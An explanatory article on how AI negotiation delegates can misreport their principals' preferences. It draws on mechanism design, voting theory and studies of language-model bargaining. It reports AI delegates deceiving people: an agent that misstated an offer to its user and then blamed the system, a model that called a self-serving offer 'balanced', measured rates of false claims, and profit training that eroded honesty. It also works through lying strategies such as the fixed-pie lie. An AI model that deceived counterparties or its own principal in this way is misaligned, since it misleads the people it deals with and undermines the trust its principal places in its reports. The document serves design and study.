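# Strategic manipulation when AI delegates disclose their principals' preferences

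## What AI delegates disclose and why disclosure is risky

An AI delegate is a software agent, today usually built on a large language model, that negotiates for a person or an organisation, called its *principal*. Two delegates can often reach a better agreement if each tells the other what its principal wants, because two parties rarely care about the same things to the same degree. But this exchange also makes strategic manipulation possible. A delegate can state preferences that its principal does not have, or use the other side's true preferences to demand more. A *disclosure protocol* is a procedure that sets who states which preferences, to whom and when, and how an agreement follows. Its designer tries to keep the gains from disclosure while limiting the manipulation.

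AI delegates already trade real goods. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude agents closed 186 deals for about seventy people in one week in December 2025. The paper also gives a simple example of why disclosure is risky. A buyer would like to pay $500 but would go as high as $1,000. The buyer's delegate needs to know the $1,000 limit to decide when to accept and when to walk away. But if the seller's delegate learns that limit, it knows how far it can raise the price without losing the sale.

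### Preferences, limits and agreements

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes or issues from most to least wanted, without stating by how much. A *utility* is a number for how much an outcome is worth to someone. If a couple rates three apartments 10, 9 and 2, the numbers show that they like the second almost as much as the first and that the third is much worse. A ranking would leave out the size of those gaps. Erlich, Hazon and Kraus (2018), in *Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Ordinal Preferences*, still argue for working with orderings, because people find it easier to rank outcomes than to put numbers on them.

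A *reservation value* is the worst deal a principal would accept, such as the buyer's limit of $1,000. If the seller would accept $700 or more, any price between the two limits leaves both better off than no sale, and the price only determines how they split the $300 gain.

An agreement is *efficient* if no change could improve it for one side without hurting the other. A sale at $710 and a sale at $990 are both efficient, so an efficient agreement need not be fair. Walking away from the sale is inefficient.

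The *rule* is the part of a protocol that turns reported preferences into an outcome, and a *misreport* is a stated preference that differs from the true one. A rule is *strategy-proof* if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A bidder's own bid affects whether it wins but not the price it pays, so it can't gain by bidding anything other than its true value. If the winner pays its own bid instead, a bidder can gain by bidding slightly below its true value, so the rule is *manipulable*.

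### Three machines

Ada and Ben share three machines, A, B and C. Each machine has one unit of time, which they can divide in any proportion. Ada ranks the machines A, B, C and Ben ranks them C, B, A. A first choice scores 3 points, a second choice 2 and a third choice 1. For simplicity, these points are also the true value of each machine's time to them, so half of machine B is worth one point to either.

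| | Machine A | Machine B | Machine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada's points | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Ben's points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Ada's share | all | half | none |
| Ben's share | none | half | all |

The shares in the table come from the *equal-points rule*, which picks the efficient split that gives both sides the same number of reported points. Steven Brams and Alan Taylor proposed the general form under the name Adjusted Winner, and *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015) describes it in two steps. A mediator first gives each item to whoever reported more points for it. Ada receives A and Ben receives C. They tie on B, so suppose it goes to Ben. Ada now has 3 points and Ben has 5. The mediator then moves items, or fractions of them, from the side with more points to the other, starting with the item whose two reported values are closest in ratio, which here is machine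 B. When half of B has moved, each side has 4 points and the procedure stops.

If the two delegates had not known each other's preferences, they might well have split every machine evenly, which gives each side 1.5 + 1 + 0.5 = 3 points. Honest disclosure gives each side 4 points, a third more. The total of 8 is the most the machines can yield, so Ada could gain more only if Ben got less.

Aziz and colleagues prove that Adjusted Winner is the only procedure that is efficient, gives both sides equal points and divides at most one item. People have used it in divorce settlements. But these properties hold for the points the two sides report, and a delegate can shift the split in its principal's favour by misreporting preferences.

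Language-model delegates can achieve the same gain from disclosure, and can also lose it. Erdogan and colleagues present three conversations between two Claude Sonnet 5 agents that trade two goods. When each agent knew only its own values, they swapped one unit of each good. When each also saw the other's ranking, they swapped two of each and doubled the total gain. When each saw the other's exact values, one agent got two units in exchange for one, which raised its own gain but lowered the total. The example is hand-picked and other models behave differently, but it distinguishes using information to find a trade that creates value from using it to capture more of that value for one side.

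### Misreporting, exploitation and leakage

*Misreporting* is the risk that a delegate lies about what its principal wants. For example, an agent competing for a shared resource may overstate its priority or need (*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, 2026).

*Exploitation* means using the other side's honest disclosure to leave it with worse terms. In the benchmark from *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026), a rule-based delegate earned 70% of the available surplus, but earned none when it added one sentence stating its principal's limit.

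*Leakage* is private information that others can infer from statements, offers, timing or the final agreement. In the example of the three machines, Ada's delegate can work out Ben's whole ranking from the final split because, given Ada's report, each of the six rankings Ben could submit leads to a different split. The delegate can then use that ranking the next time the two sides negotiate.

The harm from exploitation depends on the counterparty. Liu scripted the counterparty to offer exactly the disclosed limit and refuse to move from it, and describes this as deliberately harsher than the behaviour of current language models. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents who received the other side's preferences modelled them accurately and early but did not reliably get better deals as a result. This is some reassurance for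 now, but it seems a poor basis for a protocol because it relies on the other delegate negotiating badly.

### Five kinds of protocol

In *free conversation*, the delegates exchange messages and offers and decide for themselves what to reveal. They don't have to tell the truth. Economists call this *cheap talk* because a false statement carries no more penalty than a true one. In a trading game that Erdogan and colleagues ran, a GPT-5.1 agent called its counteroffer "more balanced" while raising its own share of the gains from 26.7% to 93.3%. The other agent objected, and the two then reached a more even deal. Conversation can therefore correct a misleading claim, but only if the listener notices it.

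A *mutual exchange of orderings followed by a formula* avoids haggling. Ada's delegate sends Ben's delegate the full ranking A, B, C, receives the full ranking C, B, A in return, and both apply the equal-points rule. A delegate that reads the other ranking before sending its own can adjust its report accordingly.

With *reports to a mediator*, each delegate sends its preferences to a third party or a program, which applies the rule and announces the outcome. Neither side needs to see the other's report. Erdogan and colleagues tried a mediator that proposed the trade with the largest total gain, which went ahead only if both agents accepted. This mediator came close to the best possible outcome when it had exact values, whereas agents who negotiated directly on the same markets did better when they knew only rankings. However, the mediator holds everything that both principals would rather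 keep private.

Some protocols use *offers without stated preferences*. Erlich and colleagues study one in which two parties take turns proposing an outcome, may not repeat a proposal, and must accept the last outcome left. Each party can refuse every offer except a final one, so it can block roughly the bottom half of its own ranking. In an example with six outcomes, the party that moves first ranks them 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 from best to worst and can block 2 and 1. The other ranks them 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and can block 6, 4 and 5. Rational players end at outcome 3, the only one that neither party can block.

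When a deal has many parts, listing whole outcomes becomes impractical. *An Efficient Protocol for Negotiation over Combinatorial Domains with Incomplete Information* (Li, Vo and Kowalczyk, 2012) describes a protocol in which agents build the agreement one attribute at a time. Each agent proposes the branch that could still lead to its best available result, and a branch opens further once both have proposed it. A second phase searches for changes that help one side without hurting the other. Neither agent states its preferences or sees the other's individual proposals, although the branches that open reveal some information.

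The last kind is *computation on hidden inputs*. Cryptographic methods called secure multi-party computation let two computers jointly calculate a formula's result without revealing their inputs to each other. The delegates could use these methods to apply the equal-points rule without a mediator who reads both rankings. Ada's delegate would still see the final split and could work out Ben's ranking from it. Either delegate could also still submit a false ranking.

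### The revelation principle

The *revelation principle*, a result from the 1970s, reduces the number of protocols a designer has to consider. It states that a mediator can reproduce any outcome that rational parties reach in equilibrium, under any protocol, by using a protocol in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no party gains by changing only its own strategy.

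Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, gives the proof in a paragraph. Suppose a protocol has an equilibrium, and each party instead confidentially tells a mediator its true preferences. The mediator works out what each party would have said in the old protocol, including any lies, applies the old rule to those statements, and announces the result. A party that could gain by lying to the mediator could also have gained by changing its strategy in the old protocol, which is impossible in an equilibrium.

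In Myerson's own example, a mediator's pricing rule gives traders a reason to lie. An object is worth either $0 or $80 to its seller and either $100 or $20 to a buyer, each with equal probability, and each trader knows only its own value. The mediator recommends a sale whenever the reported values allow one, at the price halfway between them. If the buyer is honest, a seller whose value is $0 expects a profit of $30 from an honest report, because the price will be $10 or $50 with equal probability. If the seller claims a value of $80 instead, the object sells only half the time, but for $90, so the expected profit is $45. The seller therefore does better by lying, and a buyer with a value of $100 has the same reason to lie.

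These two are the eager traders. Myerson's numbers give a symmetric equilibrium in which each eager trader claims to be the reluctant type 60% of the time and expects a profit of $18, less than the $30 each would have had if both had been honest. The revelation principle turns this into an honest protocol in which the mediator collects true values and then treats each eager trader as reluctant with the same 60% probability. Honesty is now a best reply, but each eager trader still expects only $18.

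The principle narrows the search for a better protocol to those in which honesty is an equilibrium. Among these, Myerson finds one where two eager traders always trade at $50, and an eager trader facing a reluctant one trades with probability 5/6 at the reluctant trader's limit. An eager trader now expects $33.33 from honesty and no more from lying. But in one case out of twelve, the mediator has to refuse a sale that could have benefited both sides. The two traders also need to report separately, because an eager seller who learned before reporting that the buyer had reported eagerness would expect $66.67 from lying and only $50 from telling the truth.

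Delegation to AI agents strains several assumptions of the revelation principle. The designer has to know the equilibrium that the mediator will imitate. Dube (2026), in *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, points out that this requires knowing the parties' payoffs and their beliefs about each other, and that computing an equilibrium is generally intractable even with that knowledge. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) notes that a protocol with a good honest equilibrium can also have worse equilibria, and the principle does not guarantee that the parties will avoid them.

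Another assumption is that a trusted operator commits to the rule. In Myerson's protocol, the operator must not revive the refused sale, even though the reports have just shown that a deal would help. The temptation to break the rule grows over several rounds. Doval and Skreta (2018), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study a designer who can bind itself for the current period but not for later ones. The designer can then use an honest report to decide what to charge next time, so a party that foresees this may prefer to lie now. Their remedy treats what the designer learns as part of the design, so that a protocol specifies the information it releases as well as the outcome.

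Finally, the classical theory assumes that people speak for themselves. A principal who speaks through a delegate needs one that shares the principal's aims. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) call this problem between a person and a machine "vertical", and the problem between two principals "horizontal". Economists have long studied the vertical problem with human employees. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that the same analysis fits AI agents, which hold information their principals cannot see and may pursue goals their principals did not set.

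The failure can be mundane. In a negotiation over hats, books and a ball in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), the other side offered an agent's user two hats. The agent told its user that the offer was two hats and the ball, and the user approved. The agent then recognised the mistake in its written reasoning, but blamed the system in its next message to the user.

A principal also has a reason to lie to a delegate that serves it poorly. Dube proves that honesty toward one's own delegate is optimal exactly when an honest description leads the delegate to take the best action that any description could have produced. For example, a bidding delegate may have a safety rule that caps its bids at 40% of the value its principal reports, while the best bid is half the true value. The principal then does best to report 1.25 times the true value, so the protocol receives a bid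 based on a misreport even though the delegate followed its instructions exactly.

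## Estimating what a false ordering can win

A designer needs to estimate how much someone can gain by lying before deciding how much to do to prevent it. In the three-machine example, Ada gets 4 points if both sides are honest. One false ordering can get her from 1 to 5 points, depending on who picks the final split.

### Copying the other side's ordering

Suppose Ben's delegate goes first and honestly reports C, B, A. Ada's delegate replies that Ada has the same ordering. If that were true, each machine would be worth the same to both sides, and they would have nothing to trade. A fair split would then give each side 3 of the 6 points. Ada's delegate offers to keep A and B and give up C.

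| | Ada gets A and B | Ben gets C |
|---|---|---|
| Points on the reported orderings | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 |
| Points on the true orderings | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 |

Ben's delegate can check this offer against both reports and will find it equal and efficient. The split is also efficient on the true orderings, because the points still add up to 8. Compared with the honest outcome, the lie moves one point from Ben to Ada, so an auditor who looked only for waste would not detect the lie.

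Under the false ordering, many other splits also look like 3 to 3. If the delegates halved every machine, Ada would actually get 3 points, one fewer than if her delegate had been honest. If Ben's delegate tested the claim by offering the reverse, with C for Ada and the other two machines for Ben, she would get only 1. The lie earns Ada 5 points because her delegate makes the offer and Ben's delegate accepts it.

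### When both delegates lie

Ben's delegate can use the same trick if it knows or guesses Ada's ordering, perhaps from an earlier negotiation. Ada's delegate then claims C, B, A and Ben's claims A, B, C. The equal-points rule gives Ada machine C and half of B, and gives Ben machine A and the other half of B. Each side gets 4 points under its reported ordering but only 2 under its true one, because it gets the machine it wants least. Halving every machine would have given each side 3.

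The table shows the true points for each combination, with Ada's points first. It assumes that when only one delegate lies, that delegate also makes the offer.

| | Ben's delegate is honest | Ben's delegate copies Ada |
|---|---|---|
| Ada's delegate is honest | 4, 4 | 3, 5 |
| Ada's delegate copies Ben | 5, 3 | 2, 2 |

Ada's delegate does better by lying if Ben's is honest, scoring 5 points instead of 4, but does better by being honest if Ben's lies, scoring 3 instead of 2. This is a game of Chicken, named after the contest in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve but would rather swerve than crash. In the better-known Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does.

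Chicken has two equilibria in which one side lies and the other tells the truth, and each side would prefer to be the liar. In a third equilibrium, each delegate lies half the time and expects 3.5 points. Both then lie in one negotiation in four and get 2 points each. A delegate that could convince the other side that it always lies would benefit, since the other side's best response would be honesty. Lying back would punish the liar, but in a single negotiation the punisher would also get one point less than by being honest.

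### When a formula sets the split

The picture changes if neither delegate makes an offer. Suppose a program collects both orderings and applies the equal-points rule, and halves every machine if the two reports are identical. Ben's delegate is honest. Ada's delegate can send any of six orderings:

| Ada's reported ordering | Ada's share | Ada's true points | Ben's true points |
|---|---|---|---|
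| A, B, C (honest) | A and half of B | 4 | 4 |
| B, A, C | A and 0.6 of B | 4.2 | 3.8 |
| B, C, A | B and half of A | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| C, A, B | A and half of C | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| A, C, B | A and 0.4 of C | 3.4 | 3.8 |
| C, B, A (Ben's ordering) | half of each | 3 | 3 |

Only one of the five false orderings raises Ada's true total, and the gain is small. When Ada's delegate reports B, A, C, it claims 3 points for B, 2 for A and 1 for C. The program first gives A and B to Ada and C to Ben, which makes 5 reported points against 3. It then moves part of B to Ben until the reported totals are equal. This happens when Ada keeps 0.6 of B, since 2 + 3 × 0.6 and 3 + 2 × 0.4 both equal 3.8. Her true total is 3 + 2 × 0.6 = 4.2, and Ben's is 3.8.

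If Ben's delegate also overstates B, by reporting B, C, A, the two claims on B are equal again. The program halves B and each side gets 4 points, the same as if both had been honest. Neither delegate can then gain by switching to another ordering, but anyone who used these reports to learn what Ada and Ben want would be misled.

Overstating B also requires knowledge of Ben's ordering. Ada gains 0.2 points if Ben ranks A last, as he does in two of his six possible orderings, and loses between 0.3 and 0.5 points against the other four. If Ada's delegate considers all six equally likely, it expects 3.6 points from honesty and 3.4 from this lie.

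The result depends heavily on the instruction to halve every machine when the reports match. Suppose the program instead starts with everything on Ben's side and moves tied machines to Ada in alphabetical order until the points are equal. If Ada's delegate copies Ben's ordering, the program moves A, then B, and stops at 3 reported points each. Ada again gets 5 points by her true preferences, although her delegate never made an offer. The harm from a false ordering therefore depends on who or what chooses among deals that look equal. In this example, a liar who chooses the deal gains a full point, while a neutral tie-break limits the gain to at most 0.2.

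### The fixed-pie lie

Gratch, Nazari and Johnson (2016), in *The Misrepresentation Game*, studied the first of these lies in a general form. Two parties divide several issues. Each party ranks the issues and values a deal by adding up its rank points, as Ada and Ben do. The liar knows the other side's ordering, and the other side accepts any deal that looks efficient and equal. The liar then faces an optimisation problem with two levels:

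- Outer level: choose the false weights āᵢ that maximise the true value Σ aᵢxᵢ.
- Inner level: the amounts xᵢ must maximise the claimed value Σ āᵢxᵢ, subject to Σ āᵢxᵢ ≤ Σ bᵢyᵢ and xᵢ + yᵢ ≤ Lᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the liar's true weight on issue i and bᵢ is the other side's. The liar receives xᵢ of the issue, the other side receives yᵢ, and Lᵢ is the amount available. The inner level finds the deals that would look fair if the false ordering were true. The outer level picks the false ordering whose fair-looking deal is worth the most to the liar under the true weights aᵢ.

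Gratch and Nguyen proved in a companion report that if every issue has the same amount to divide, the best false ordering is the other side's ordering. Gratch and colleagues call this the *fixed-pie lie*, because it makes the parties seem to be fighting over a pie that no trade can enlarge. People often start a negotiation assuming this, so the lie confirms what they already believe. In the paper's example with three kinds of fruit, the deal appears to give each side 3 but actually gives the liar 5, as with Ada's machines.

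They then computed the result for all 14,400 pairs of orderings over five issues (120 × 120). With divisible issues, the lie beat honesty in every case except when the two true orderings were the same. The honest side always got 7.5 of its 15 points. When each issue had to go entirely to one side, the lie sometimes gained nothing but never lost anything.

The gain depends on how much the two sides' orderings differ. With five divisible issues and exactly opposite orderings, each side gets 10.5 points if both are honest. If one side tells the fixed-pie lie, it gets 12.75 points and the victim gets 7.5. The liar therefore gains 2.25 points and the victim loses 3. Unlike the lie about three machines, this one reduces the total value, because the liar gets part of an issue that the other side wanted more.

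These results are for an ideally placed liar that knows the other ordering, faces an honest counterpart and makes the offer. They therefore measure the most that copying could win, and the liar should gain less under a protocol that removes any of these advantages.

### When the liar has to ask first

A liar that doesn't know the other side's ordering has to learn it, and people usually expect something in return for an answer. Gratch and colleagues simulated this with two parties who had opposite orderings over five issues. The lying agent asked between one and ten questions of the form "do you like apples better than oranges?", chosen to reduce the largest loss it could suffer from a wrong guess. After each answer, it had to state one of its own preferences. It then made a single offer, which its truthful opponent accepted only if it looked fair given what the agent had said.

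Three agents answered in different ways. One echoed each preference it heard, building up the fixed-pie lie one statement at a time. Another made the statement that would help its opponent least. The third was honest and as helpful as possible. Both strategic agents earned more than the honest one when they asked few questions. The echoing agent did best once it had asked enough to learn the opponent's whole ordering. For numbers of questions in between, honesty sometimes earned the most.

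An agent that lies early may later have to accept something it doesn't want or admit that it lied. For example, it might claim to like apples best when it likes them least, then discover that its opponent likes them least too. Ada's delegate runs the same risk if it has to report before it sees Ben's ordering. Suppose it claims C, B, A because it believes Ben wants C most, but Ben's ordering is A, B, C, the same as Ada's true one. The equal-points rule then gives Ada machine C and half of B, which are worth 2 points under her true ordering. She would have received 3 points by reporting honestly.

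### Whether people accept the lie

To test whether real people would be fooled by a false ordering, Gratch and colleagues showed 75 online participants a scripted dialogue about dividing a basket of fruit. The partner always made the same offer, and only its statements about its preferences differed.

| What the partner said | Accepted the offer | Fairness rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed the participant's preferences | 88% | 3.73 |
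| Honestly stated its different preferences | 58% | 2.81 |
| Asked questions but revealed nothing | 56% | 3.04 |

Participants who heard the truth could see that the partner was keeping most of the gain from trade, and many refused. The liar hid that gain. Ratings of trust in the partner did not differ significantly between the groups.

The honest partner in this experiment made a greedy offer, so the result doesn't show that lying beats an honest, fair offer. The participants also had nothing at stake. But a follow-up, *Fixed-pie Lie in Action* (Nazari, Lucas and Gratch, 2017), used live negotiations between people and an agent, and the lying agent again won more points while seeming fair and honest. When the agent pushed for still more, people were dissatisfied.

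An AI delegate may be easier or harder to fool than these participants. One that accepts anything above its principal's reservation value would take the greedy offer with or without the lie. The lie matters most against a delegate that weighs fairness and assesses it from the reported orderings.

### Asking for less than one wants

So far the liar has exaggerated its interest in something. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) describes lies that understate it. In the paper's examples, two agents rearrange blocks on a table and negotiate over who does the work. Each declares a goal, and a formula divides the work based on the declared goals.

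In one example, each agent would need 8 moves to reach its goal alone, but together they can reach both goals in 8 moves total. If both are honest, each expects to make 4 moves and so saves 4. The first agent really wants a black block on top of a grey one in a certain place, but it claims that any block underneath would do. It could reach that stated goal alone in 2 moves, so it appears to have no reason to make more than 2, and the second agent has to make the other 6. Only one arrangement satisfies both the second agent's goal and the first agent's stated goal, and it happens to satisfy the first agent's real goal too. By lying, the first agent saves 6 moves instead of 4, while the second saves only 2.

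An agent can gain by lying even when the two goals conflict. In another example, the agents toss a coin to decide whose goal they will both work on, and each expects a utility of 2. The first agent then claims that an easier alternative, which is imaginary, would also satisfy it. The formula then raises the first agent's chance of winning the toss from 1/2 to 4/7. Its true expected utility rises to about 2.57, and the other agent's falls to about 1.43. The agents never carry out the imaginary alternative, because working together on the real goal takes less work.

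These lies depend on the agent getting its hidden goal without giving anything up for it. Zlotkin and Rosenschein contrast this with simpler settings in which agents only divide separate tasks, such as delivering letters. An agent that hides a letter there has to deliver it itself, which can remove the gain from hiding it. A designer can ask of any protocol whether the agreement will achieve a principal's goal even if the delegate hides it.

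Zlotkin and Rosenschein could not construct a mechanism for these block problems that makes honesty the best policy when goals are private. They also examine agents whose goals are public but who keep secret how much those goals are worth to them. Each agent is tempted to understate the worth so that it has to do less of the work. As with Ada and Ben, an agent can gain by lying alone, but both can lose if both lie. Here, if both understate the worth too much, they may fail to reach an agreement that would have helped them both.

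### Lying to a bargaining formula

Economists have studied the case where both sides lie as effectively as they can. Much of this work concerns the *Nash bargaining rule*, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. The rule uses utilities, so a party can lie about both the order and the strength of its preferences.

Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, illustrates the incentive with a country negotiating to join the European Union. The two sides bargain over a tariff between 0 and 1, which the country wants high and the Union wants low. If both utilities are linear in the tariff, the rule sets it at 1/2. If the country's utility is instead the square root of the tariff, so that each further increase matters less to it, the rule sets the tariff at 1/3. The country is then more risk-averse,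 meaning it would give up more to avoid a gamble. Because the rule gives a more risk-averse party worse terms, the country has a reason to hide its risk aversion.

Crawford and Varian (1979), in *Distortion of preferences and the Nash theory of bargaining*, analysed the case where everyone knows the parties' orderings and only the shape of their utilities is private. Kıbrıs (2002) reports in *Misrepresentation of Utilities in Bargaining* that each side's best strategy is then to claim the least curved utility function that fits its known ordering, whatever the other side claims. When the parties are dividing a single good, the two exaggerations cancel out, much as they do when both delegates overstate machine B, and each side gets an equal share.

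If the orderings are private too, no report is best in every situation. Sobel (1981), in *Distortion of Utilities and the Bargaining Problem*, proved that some good outcomes can still occur when both sides may misreport their utilities. Given the true utilities, a division can be found by giving both sides the same budget and setting prices so that, when each buys the best bundle it can afford, together they buy exactly what is available. For a class of bargaining rules that includes Nash's, any such division is an equilibrium outcome of the game in which both sides may misreport.

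The honest split of the three machines is such a division. If A and C cost 3 each, B costs 2, and each side has a budget of 4, Ada can buy A and half of B, Ben can buy C and the other half, and neither can afford anything better. In the equilibrium that supports this split, both delegates report the prices as their values. These reports are false and identical, so many divisions look equally good, and the delegates' proposals for breaking the tie select the honest split. Sobel makes these proposals part of each side's strategy, so the outcome again depends heavily on the choice among deals that look equal.

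This is only partly reassuring. Kıbrıs notes that manipulation can also lead to inefficient outcomes. Sobel's result concerns equilibria, so it doesn't apply when an honest delegate faces a skilled liar, as in the case where Ben loses a point.

### How often language models lie

The lies above are the best available, and actual delegates may not find them. Two studies from 2026 measured what language models do when they negotiate. Newer models, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, have since succeeded the ones both studies tested, so the studies' figures may not describe the delegates a firm would use today.

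In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 13 models negotiate against each other in three scenarios adapted from business-school courses. The models were GPT-5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast, Grok 3, Grok 3 Mini and ERNIE 4.5. One scenario involved only the price of a contractor's job, while the other two, a job offer and a patent licence, involved several issues. A GPT-5 judge read each transcript alongside both sides' private instructions and counted materially false claims. The table gives the number of such claims per message for eight of the models, run without added planning tools.

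| Model | Price only | Several issues |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.23 |
| o4-mini-high | 0.47 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Grok 3 | 0.35 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| Grok 4 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Of the 13 models, all but Gemini 3 Pro lied more often when they bargained only over price. Zhu and colleagues suggest that price bargaining leaves little to argue with except claims the other side can't check, such as costs, urgency and rival quotes. The result is mildly encouraging for protocols that exchange orderings, which are useful only when there are several issues. But the count covers false claims of every kind and doesn't separate out false orderings.

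The lies were also associated with only small gains. In the deals over several issues, a side that told one more lie per message than its opponent got about 3.2 percentage points more of the total gain. By contrast, copying Ben's ordering raises Ada's share of the points from 50% to 62.5%. The comparison is rough, because the *PieArena* figure is a correlation across many kinds of lie, but it suggests that these models were not lying very skilfully.

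Small differences between models deserve little weight. The GPT-5 judge's counts correlated fairly well with those of human annotators (0.755, where 1 is a perfect correlation). But when Zhu and colleagues gave the same transcripts to eight judge models, their judgments about the lies agreed only weakly. The rate of lying also depends on the set-up. Adding private steps for planning and for tracking the negotiation lowered Claude Opus 4.5's overall rate from 0.27 to 0.19 lies per message but raised GPT-4.1's from 0.33 to 0.46.

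### Whether language models believe lies

In *Used Car Salesbots?*, Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026) measured both lying and belief. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. Two copies of a model bargained for up to six rounds over the price of a cheap item, such as a kilogram of rice. In some trials, one side knew both reservation values, while the other knew only its own and the range that contained its opponent's.

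A GPT-5.2 judge scored the informed side's honesty from 0 to 4, where 0 meant outright lies, 1 meant misleading but technically true statements, and 2 meant withholding information without lying. All five models averaged between 1.0 and 1.3. The judge also scored how much the uninformed side believed what it heard, where 2 meant weighing claims critically and 3 meant tending to trust them. These averages were between 2.2 and 2.7.

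Although the informed agents misled and the uninformed agents were somewhat trusting, the uninformed side got the better deal, taking between 58% and 70% of the available gain, depending on the model and the role. Bargaining theory predicts the opposite. Miceli-Barone and colleagues attribute this to the uninformed side opening with an ambitious price and the informed side conceding towards it. This result fits the earlier finding by Cosentino and colleagues that agents often fail to profit from knowing the other side's preferences.

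Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with reinforcement learning that rewarded only its own bargaining profit. A trained buyer moved the price in its favour by about 45% of the available gain, and its honesty score fell by 0.35. Trained sellers' scores fell by up to 0.72. In one version, the trained seller pushed the average price above the buyer's reservation value, so the untrained buyer lost money. When the researchers trained one model to play both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals, and the total gain fell by as much as 14% of what was available.

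The model was not explicitly rewarded for deception. The experiment tested only one small model, with step-by-step reasoning switched off, in single negotiations over price, so it doesn't show how well a stronger model would learn to misreport an ordering. Still, firms have an obvious motive to train their delegates for profit, and a designer who relies on off-the-shelf models being poor liars is assuming that firms won't do so.

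## Choosing a rule that makes truthful reports the best reports

The equal-points rule sometimes gives a delegate a reason to misreport, even when a program applies it and neither side makes an offer. A designer could instead look for a strategy-proof rule, under which a delegate never gains by lying. Such rules exist for many negotiations, but most give up part of the gain that disclosure was supposed to bring. The designer has to weigh that loss against the harm from lying.

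### A points vote with three delegates

Suppose the delegates of Ada, Ben and Cleo must choose one of four suppliers, a, b, c and d, using the *Borda count*. Each delegate ranks the suppliers, and a supplier earns 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second, 1 for each third and none for a last. The supplier with the most points wins.

| | All honest | Ada's delegate lies | All three lie |
|---|---|---|---|
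| Ada's report | abcd | acdb | acdb |
| Ben's report | bacd | bacd | bcda |
| Cleo's report | badc | badc | bcda |
| Points for a | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Points for b | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Points for c | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Points for d | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Winner | b | a | b and c tie |

Ada's delegate can't give a more points, so it takes points from b by ranking b last, and a wins 7 to 6. If the other two delegates expect this, they can rank a last in the same way. Then b and c tie, and a coin toss could select c, even though all three principals prefer both a and b to it.

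Borda told critics of his scheme that it was "intended only for honest men", according to Shah's lecture slides on voting. Other ways of counting rankings might seem likely to do better with dishonest voters.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved in the 1970s that no other way of counting solves the problem in general. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, states the result exactly. Take any rule that asks each party for a ranking, uses no chance and selects a single outcome. At least one of the following is then true:

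- The rule is manipulable.
- The rule is dictatorial, meaning that one party always gets its first choice among the possible outcomes.
- The rule allows no more than two possible outcomes.

The theorem assumes that a party might rank the outcomes in any order. Its conclusion still holds when we consider only cases in which no option is worse for everyone than another, as Campbell and Kelly (2015) prove in *Strategy-proofness on the Non-Paretian Subdomain*. Their proof starts from three people and three options.

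A rule counts as manipulable if even one party can gain by lying in one situation, so some manipulable rules still give particular parties no reason to lie. Bonanno's *Misrepresentation of Preferences* gives an example in which three parties each vote for a favourite. One party's vote counts for 1.5 points and the others' for 1, so the extra weight matters only when all three favourites differ. The party with the heavier vote can never gain by lying, but when all three favourites differ, either of the others may do better by voting for its second choice. A designer who distrusts one delegate could give it the heavier vote, but this would favour that delegate's principal.

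### Why two delegates are enough

The theorem, usually presented as a result about elections, applies equally to two delegates choosing among three deals. Each delegate can report any of six rankings, which makes 36 possible pairs of reports. Bonanno counts more than 282 billion rules that pick a deal whenever both sides rank it first. Only two are strategy-proof: always picking Ada's first choice and always picking Ben's.

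Bonanno's proof works through the pairs of reports. Call the deals x, y and z, and suppose Ada's delegate reports xyz while Ben's reports yzx. The outcome can't be z, because Ada's delegate could then do better by reporting yxz. Both reports would rank y first, so y would win, and Ada prefers y to z. So the outcome is x or y. Suppose it is x.

1. Ben ranks x last here. If his delegate could change the outcome with any other report, it would gain by doing so. Under a strategy-proof rule x must therefore win whatever Ben's delegate reports.
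2. If Ada's true ranking is xzy, her delegate could secure x by reporting xyz, so the honest report has to secure it too. Ada now gets x whenever her delegate ranks it first.
3. Suppose next that Ada's ranking is yxz and Ben's is zyx. The outcome can't be z, because Ada's delegate could rank x first and get x. It can't be x, because Ben's delegate could report yzx, and y would win as the shared favourite. So y wins, which is Ada's first choice again.

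The same kind of reasoning determines the outcomes for the remaining pairs, and Ada gets her first choice in all of them. If the outcome at the start had been y instead of x, Ben would have been the dictator.

### Gibbard's theorem for any procedure

Letting the delegates talk instead of asking them for rankings would not solve the problem. *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (Gibbard, 1973) derives the result about voting from a theorem about *game forms*, which are procedures that turn the parties' actions, including anything they say, into an outcome.

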